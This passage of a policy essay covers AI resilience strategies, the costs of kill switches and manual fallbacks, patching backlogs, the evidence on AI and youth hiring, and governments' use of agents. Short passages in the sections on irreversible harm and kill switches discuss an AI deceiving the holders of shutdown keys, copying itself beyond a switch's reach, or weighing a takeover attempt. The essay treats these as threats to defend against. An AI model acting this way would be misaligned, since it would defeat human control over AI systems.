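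Jackson illustrates this with a late starter whose accident costs are 5% lower than the leader's. In his example, AI brings each country £100 billion a year in benefits. If accidents cost the leader £98 billion a year, they cost the late starter £93.1 billion, so the leader gains £2 billion a year and the late starter £6.9 billion. A late starter that begins five years after the leader then overtakes it about seven years after the leader began. If accidents cost the leader only £20 billion a year, the leader gains £80 billion a year and the late starter £81 billion, and the late starter doesn't catch up until 405 years after the leader began. Resilience is therefore a decisive advantage only if accidents consume most of the benefits, and Jackson accepts that it matters less in milder futures.

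In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) are more concerned with war. They argue that an all-out race is dangerous if each state believes the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy draws on the Cold War, when a state that could ride out a nuclear attack and still respond had less reason to fire at the first warning. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

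The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt it. Since nobody can predict every harm, they recommend building resilience through measures such as incident reporting and better cyberdefence. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands because they think this would create single points of failure.

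All three would strengthen the systems around AI without first settling when AGI will arrive. Their agreement is useful evidence that such measures are robust, but it is weaker than three independent findings because Jackson, Frelinger and Mueller all write for RAND, and Jackson presents his strategy as a companion to Rideout. The agreement also does not extend to every measure. A rival could easily mistake new military countermeasures for preparations to attack, a risk that training hospital schedulers does not carry.

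In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gave similar advice in joint guidance on agents, announced by CISA (2026). As TinyFish quotes it, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and tests mature.

### Harm that is too fast or cannot be undone

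Resilience measures take time to work. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached roughly 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too fast for any crisis committee to meet. Most networks still recovered within days, because restarting a machine removed the worm and a patch kept it out.

An agent's speed is most dangerous when the damage is permanent. A hospital can restore its schedule after an agent deletes it, but it cannot recall stolen patient records or undo a patient's death. Once a dangerous model's weights are public, shutting down one copy achieves little. Resilience can still reduce such harm, for instance by limiting how many records one agent can reach, but that limit has to be in place beforehand.

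None of the three arguments fully answers this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest if change is slow. Jackson deliberately sets aside the most extreme futures and says resilience supplements prevention. Frelinger and Mueller address conflict between states more than an AI that no state controls.

Gruetzemacher tries to extend resilience to the worst cases. He proposes physical shutdown controls for energy systems and hardware that prevents robots from acting without cryptographic authorisation. Such barriers could allow people to regain control when they otherwise could not, because even a very intelligent AI cannot break physical or mathematical limits, but it could deceive the people who hold the keys. He also suggests that strong defences might deter an AI from trying to take over. This assumes that the AI knows about the defences and weighs its chances of success.

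### What a no-regret measure costs

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments would benefit society whether or not a new risk appears. Jackson makes a similar case for measures that also protect against older threats. Most of them still cost money every year, and some create new weaknesses:

| Measure | Main cost | Who pays | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Extra staff and regular drills | Operators, then customers or taxpayers | Older equipment may have security flaws |
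| A second AI supplier | Higher prices and more training | The hospital or company | More outside connections to protect |
| Faster software updates | Testing and interrupted services | Software makers and users | A faulty update reaches more machines before anyone notices |
| A central register of incidents | Staff to report and analyse them | Companies and taxpayers | Thieves could steal a list of weaknesses |
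| A remote shutdown switch | Secure equipment and tests | Suppliers and operators | Whoever controls it can stop essential services |

An organisation that pays for precautions often gets only part of the benefit, so a supplier may skip those that mainly protect others unless customers, insurers or the law make it pay for them. Jackson adds that firms may not protect themselves if they expect weaker firms to pass on the damage anyway.

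A remote shutdown switch is the hardest case because anyone who can use it to stop a dangerous system can also use it to stop a useful service. The hackers who caused the blackout in Ukraine used controls that the power companies had installed for good reasons. A government could also misuse a switch, for example by disabling a critic's systems during an election and calling it an emergency.

Suppose a switch for every hospital's agents costs £0.5 million a year. There is a 2% chance each year that hospitals will need it, and using it would then prevent £100 million of harm, so its expected benefit is £2 million. If an attacker who took it over could cause £60 million of harm, the switch is worth having only if the yearly chance of that, m, satisfies

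2 − 0.5 > 60m

so m must be below 2.5%. If hospitals had enough manual schedulers to limit the harm from an attack to £10 million, m could be as high as 15%. Manual operation makes the switch safer to own, so the ministry should pay for the schedulers first.

Two organisations could hold separate keys to a central kill switch, hospitals could isolate their own agents without using either key, and every central shutdown could expire after a few hours unless officials renewed it. A switch will not reach an agent that has copied itself elsewhere. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, argues for containment instead, though a tested switch can be part of containment if agents cannot easily leave the systems it controls.

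### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Giving defenders early access is another measure with few obvious drawbacks. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On 9 June, the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. So defenders had about two months in which few others could use such a model.

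Finding a security flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Early access to a model that is good at both can show defenders which flaws to fix, but it helps them only as fast as they can make the repairs.

Suppose a search with such a model finds 5,000 software flaws, and maintainers have fixed 200 of them. At 30 fixes a month, the other 4,800 would take 160 months, or about 13 years.

Attackers exploit only a small share of known software flaws, so fixing the few hundred most dangerous could remove much of the risk. But someone has to check each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else, and many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers for this work.

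A software patch protects users only after they install it. It also shows attackers where the flaw was, and a model that is better at exploitation lets them more quickly attack anyone who has not updated. A large improvement in AI hacking ability therefore makes slow patching more dangerous, even if AI finds no more flaws than before.

Suppose AI finds 100 serious flaws a month in hospital software and maintainers can fix 40. The backlog grows by 60 a month. Finding twice as many flaws would make it grow by 160 a month, while fixing twice as many would slow its growth to 20. Better searching helps mainly if it shows maintainers which flaws to fix first. AI can also write fixes, but people must still test them on machines that patients depend on.

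American policy addresses part of this problem. An executive order of June 2026 requires agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain powerful models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The law firm Linklaters describes a voluntary clearinghouse that will coordinate the search for flaws, check them and distribute patches. The order also asks officials to see whether existing grants can fund work on detecting flaws, but defenders who already know of more flaws than they can repair would gain more from paid maintainers, spare equipment for testing updates, and staff who can install them at small hospitals.

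## Planning for effects on work and public services

AI agents could gradually reduce the number of jobs open to new graduates without anyone being able to say when the decline began. A power cut, by contrast, has a clear time and place, so ministers can meet about it within the hour. A young translator whose applications go unanswered cannot tell whether an agent now does the work, the economy has slowed, or another candidate was better. Employers may not know either, since a manager who leaves a post empty often has several reasons.

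The losses are also uneven. National income could fall by 1% because everyone loses 1% or because one person in a hundred loses everything, and those two cases need very different responses. The people who gain, such as the managers of a hospital that spends less on paperwork, are rarely the ones who lose. Without an emergency, a government can always wait another year for better evidence, but waiting does lasting harm to some people. In 2012 the economists Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the gap took around ten years to close.

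### What the employment data show

The most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could do the tasks involved. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Exposed employment was therefore at 0.89 of its starting level, when keeping pace would have meant 1.10:

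1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

The same calculation gave 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them.

The Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris found a similar pattern in hiring across more than 1,500 occupations, using administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The drop in the exposed jobs, which include translation, journalism and word processing, amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

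Those 75,000 hires are not 75,000 lost jobs, because departures of young people from permanent jobs in exposed occupations also fell, by 23%. For example, an occupation with 100 hires and 90 departures a year would grow by 10 people. After these changes, it would have 72 hires and about 69 departures, and would still grow by about three. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports in its summary that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

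*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment in Canada generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. In jobs that require programming, however, the gains went to workers aged 30 to 49, while the number under 30 stagnated. A later Statistics Canada study of youth hiring found little sign that AI explained the decline, according to the headline of MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI.

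### What else could explain the gap

All these studies compare exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so any other difference between the two groups could produce the same result. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the Stanford team's diagnosis flawed when the headline figure was still 16%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups had also diverged before ChatGPT existed, particularly during the pandemic.

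Lambert and Schindler (2026) suspect remote work instead. People can often do the same jobs from home that a language model can do, and the shift to remote work came at nearly the same time as the spread of language models. The two researchers examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and concluded that it was too early to blame AI. Remote work may discourage employers from hiring beginners because managers find it harder to train someone they rarely meet.

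Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. In one version of their analysis, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for remote work narrowed the gap only to 15.2 points, while adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation narrowed it to 9.1. With all the adjustments together, the gap was 8 points, which could have been due to chance.

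The education result is hard to interpret because a statistical control cannot distinguish between two explanations. Graduates may be having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the smaller figure is closer to the truth. Or AI may threaten graduates' jobs because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect.

The best evidence that AI contributed to the declines is that they are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks, and do not appear in the same way where people use it as an aid. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect, and the gap in their sample is wider than in national surveys. OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) states that the evidence does not show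 that AI caused the deterioration in the job market for young people, which began before language models spread.

### Why sound studies support different policies

The American and Canadian results conflict less than they seem to, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample. The decline in exposed jobs reduced that group's employment by about six percentage points, and therefore total employment by at most 0.6 points. Employment in the whole sample still grew by about 6%. The sample shows no widespread job losses, but there is reason to worry about young people in exposed jobs.

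A finance ministry deciding whether to support the whole economy needs to know AI's total effect on employment. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that studies cannot yet determine this effect, because AI can replace some workers while raising demand for others and few firms have used it for long. An education ministry planning apprenticeships needs employment figures for people entering the workforce.

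Other decisions depend on why hiring has fallen. If AI is permanently reducing demand for junior programmers, universities should probably train fewer of them. If high interest rates are responsible, training fewer would leave a shortage when hiring recovers. The case for subsidizing employers who take on first-time workers depends less on the cause, because the subsidy helps young people whether AI, remote work or a weak economy has kept them out of work. This makes it a reasonable place to start while economists debate the cause, though it should end if hiring recovers.

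### A trigger designed for recessions

In 2019 the American economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the government send people money automatically when unemployment rises quickly. Her rule averages the unemployment rate over the latest three months and subtracts the lowest such average from the previous 12 months. Payments start when the difference reaches 0.5 percentage points. If the latest rates are 4.2%, 4.5% and 4.8%, and the lowest earlier average was 4.0%, then

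(4.2 + 4.5 + 4.8) / 3 − 4.0 = 0.5

and the payments begin. Congress has not adopted the scheme, but economists watch the indicator closely because it has tended to signal American recessions within a few months of their start. It can also mislead. In July 2024 it passed 0.5, partly because more people had started looking for work, and no recession followed.

For AI, the greater problem is harm that the rule would miss. A hypothetical country has 30 million workers, of whom 1.4 million are aged 22 to 25 and work in highly exposed occupations. If 19% of those jobs disappeared and all 266,000 people affected became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by 0.9 points in total. But the American gap took 43 months to open, and at that pace the rate would rise by only 0.25 points in any 12 months, too little to start the payments. Many of the 266,000 would also return to education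 or take other work, so the measured rise would be even smaller.

The rule can miss a slow rise in unemployment because it uses a rolling comparison. Unemployment could rise by 0.04 points every month for five years, adding 2.4 points in total, and the rule would never show a rise of more than 0.48 points. A government worried about slow change could add a second test that compares today's rate with the lowest in the past five years.

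### An indicator for young entrants

The unemployment rate for young people alone would be too noisy. Suppose a monthly survey reaches 2,000 people aged 22 to 25 in the labour force, and 8% of them are unemployed. The margin of error is then about plus or minus 1.2 points, so a half-point trigger would often go off by chance. Payroll or tax records cover far more people, but they need to include age and occupation. French administrative records already allow researchers to count hires by both. Records from the payroll company ADP lack job titles for roughly 30% of employees, and the ADP clients in the sample tend to be larger firms.

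Hiring is also a better signpost than unemployment, because the change has appeared there. The indicator could use the Stanford comparison between exposed and less exposed jobs, but that gap can grow even when exposed employment doesn't fall. If exposed employment stayed level while other employment grew by 20%, the gap would be 17%. The government could therefore require both a gap of at least 10% and a fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs. The American figures for June 2026 would meet both conditions.

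Reaching the trigger could start a subsidy of, say, £3,000 for each first-time worker hired, rising if the gap reached 20%. Employers would also claim it for people they were going to hire anyway. If they hired 110,000 first-time workers with the subsidy and would have hired 100,000 without it, the scheme would cost £330 million, or £33,000 for each additional job. That is expensive, but the government would know within a year or two whether the cost per additional job was higher than expected. Extending unemployment benefits would cost less but help fewer first-time job seekers, since in many countries people who have never had a job do not qualify.

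Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work, also expands in a crisis. Firms cut their employees' hours instead of dismissing them, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Nearly 6 million people were on the scheme in April 2020. It suits temporary shocks. If agents have permanently taken over part of the work, the scheme pays people to stay in shrinking occupations and does nothing for people looking for a first job.

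### Policies for mild, moderate and severe disruption

Some proposals go further and match whole sets of policies to different futures. The economist Anton Korinek set out three such futures in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), written for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Anthropic's 2025 survey of policy ideas groups the ideas by how badly AI might disrupt work. Anthropic collected them from economists and presented them for discussion without endorsing them.

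| Disruption | Korinek's scenario | Ideas in Anthropic's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Automation continues much as before, and wages keep growing | Training grants, tax incentives for retraining, fewer corporate tax loopholes, faster permits for AI infrastructure |
| Moderate | AGI arrives in about 20 years; wages grow at first, then collapse | Aid for workers whom AI displaces, taxes on computing or on the text that models generate |
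| Severe | AGI arrives within about five years, and the collapse comes much sooner | National investment funds with stakes in AI, value-added taxes, new taxes on business wealth |

The rows match only loosely. Korinek's second and third scenarios reach the same outcome at different speeds, whereas in Anthropic's moderate case most people may keep their jobs indefinitely.

Korinek argues that if labour loses most of its value, people will need an income that does not depend on work, such as a universal basic income. An economy run largely by machines could be rich enough to pay for it, but it is less certain that a particular country could. If the profits go to companies in the United States or China, a government elsewhere may have to support displaced workers without the tax revenue from those profits. In Korinek's scenario, wages collapse only if machines learn every valuable task, including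 those for which customers prefer a person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the adjustment so far has come through employment rather than basic pay, so the wage data give no early sign of which scenario is arriving.

Training, the main measure for mild disruption, has a mixed record. A large American trial of federally funded training found little gain in earnings after 30 months. Programmes that train people for jobs in particular high-demand industries, with qualifications that many employers recognise, have done much better. In the trials that Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed in 2022, they raised earnings in the year after training by 14% to 39%. Their success depends on predicting which jobs will exist when the course ends, which is harder when agents are improving quickly. The other measures for mild disruption include faster permits for data centres, which would benefit Anthropic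 whether or not AI displaced any workers.

Aid for displaced workers would be modelled on America's Trade Adjustment Assistance, which gave extra support to people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Officials had to certify that trade had contributed to each group's job losses. An AI scheme would require them to judge in each case whether AI had contributed, which economists cannot determine even with millions of records. The scheme would also exclude graduates who have not found work, because they have no job loss to certify, although the evidence of harm is strongest for them. Taxes on computing don't require proof that AI caused job losses, but they fall equally on a hospital that uses AI to replace clerks and one that uses it to help doctors find tumours.

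A national investment fund would share the profits of AI even if wages fell, but only if it started early and grew very large. At a return of 4%, a £50 billion fund earns £2 billion a year, or £67 for each of 30 million workers. Paying each worker £10,000 a year would take a fund of £7.5 trillion. A government that waited for severe disruption before starting a fund would have to buy shares when they were most expensive. Value-added taxes raise money faster, though they take a larger share of income from poorer households unless the government returns some of the revenue to them.

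The survey also gives no threshold for when a country should move from one group of policies to the next. This matters most for the policies that take longest to set up. A government can double a hiring subsidy in months, so it can wait until a threshold is reached, but it needs to start preparing an investment fund or a new tax system while disruption still looks mild.

### Governments as users of agents

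Public bodies also decide how quickly agents spread, because they employ millions of people in jobs exposed to AI. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that ministries, courts and regulators adopt AI under arrangements that should remain usable whether progress slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up.

An institution first tracks what AI can do, then classifies each proposed use by the kind of risk, the sensitivity of the service and whether a mistake can be reversed. For example, a department might want agents to decide disability claims. Criminals might trick the agents into paying false claims, which is a misuse risk that identity checks help reduce. The agents might misread a doctor's letter, which is a malfunction risk. Staff might gradually forget how to decide claims themselves, which Xavier would count as a systemic risk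 and which identity checks do not address.

The department sets if-then controls in advance, such as suspending the agents if the rate of successful appeals passes a certain level. It combines several safeguards so that one failure does not expose every claimant, and plans for who will review decisions and who can override them. Every three or six months, officials review incidents, near misses, changes to the model and the department's dependence on its suppliers.

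The framework needs someone who understands the test results and a senior official who sets the thresholds and answers for them, because a government cannot pass its responsibility to a contractor. A large ministry could manage this, but a small council with two IT staff would need a shared national team to do most of the monitoring. There is no evidence yet that the framework works, since it combines existing research and has not been tried.

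Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the risk of removing staff from a decision. From 2015, an automated system estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their yearly income, and demanded repayment from people whose earnings had varied during the year. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts, but the refunds could not undo years of distress. A more capable agent would avoid this crude averaging, but any error in one widely used system can affect hundreds of thousands of people before a court examines it.

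Xavier's test concerns the reversal of errors. Governments also need to ask whether they could withdraw the agents altogether, and the two answers can differ:

| Use of agents | Reversing a mistake | Withdrawing the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting letters | Easy: send the letter to the right office | Easy while a few clerks remain |
| Deciding disability claims | Possible, though late payment may cost someone their home | Slow: new assessors need months of training |
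| Scheduling operations | Impossible if a patient dies waiting | Possible only with trained schedulers |
| Maintaining a tax system's software | Usually possible from backups | Very hard if no employee understands the code |

Software maintenance may create the deepest dependence on agents, even though it looks fairly safe when officials consider only single errors. Before signing a contract, the tax authority could require records in a format that another supplier can use, and keep a small team that writes and reviews part of the code. It could then disconnect the agents for one day each year to see what its staff can still do without them.

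### Skills that fade or never form

Some measured evidence shows people losing skills when machines take over. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. With the AI switched on, patients may well have been better off than before. The lower detection rate matters when the system fails or the hospital withdraws it.

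Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. Their handling of the aircraft held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and working out what to do next. If hospital schedulers are similar, they would remember how to use the booking system but struggle to decide whose operation to move. A drill should therefore include difficult choices as well as routine bookings.

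Beginners also risk never acquiring the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that they took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, which suggests that trainees can use AI and still learn if it is designed for teaching.

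An organisation can also lose a skill without any individual forgetting it. Suppose a group of hospitals has 100 people who can schedule operations by hand, stops hiring trainees because agents do the work, and loses 8% of the team each year to retirement and other jobs. After ten years, 43 remain. If the hospitals need 60 to run a basic service without agents, they lose that ability after about six years. Since training takes two years, they would have to start hiring again by the fourth year, even though nobody had been dismissed and the yearly savings still looked good. Keeping the team at 60 would take about five trainees a year, which would also give young people first jobs in the kind of work they are finding hardest to enter.
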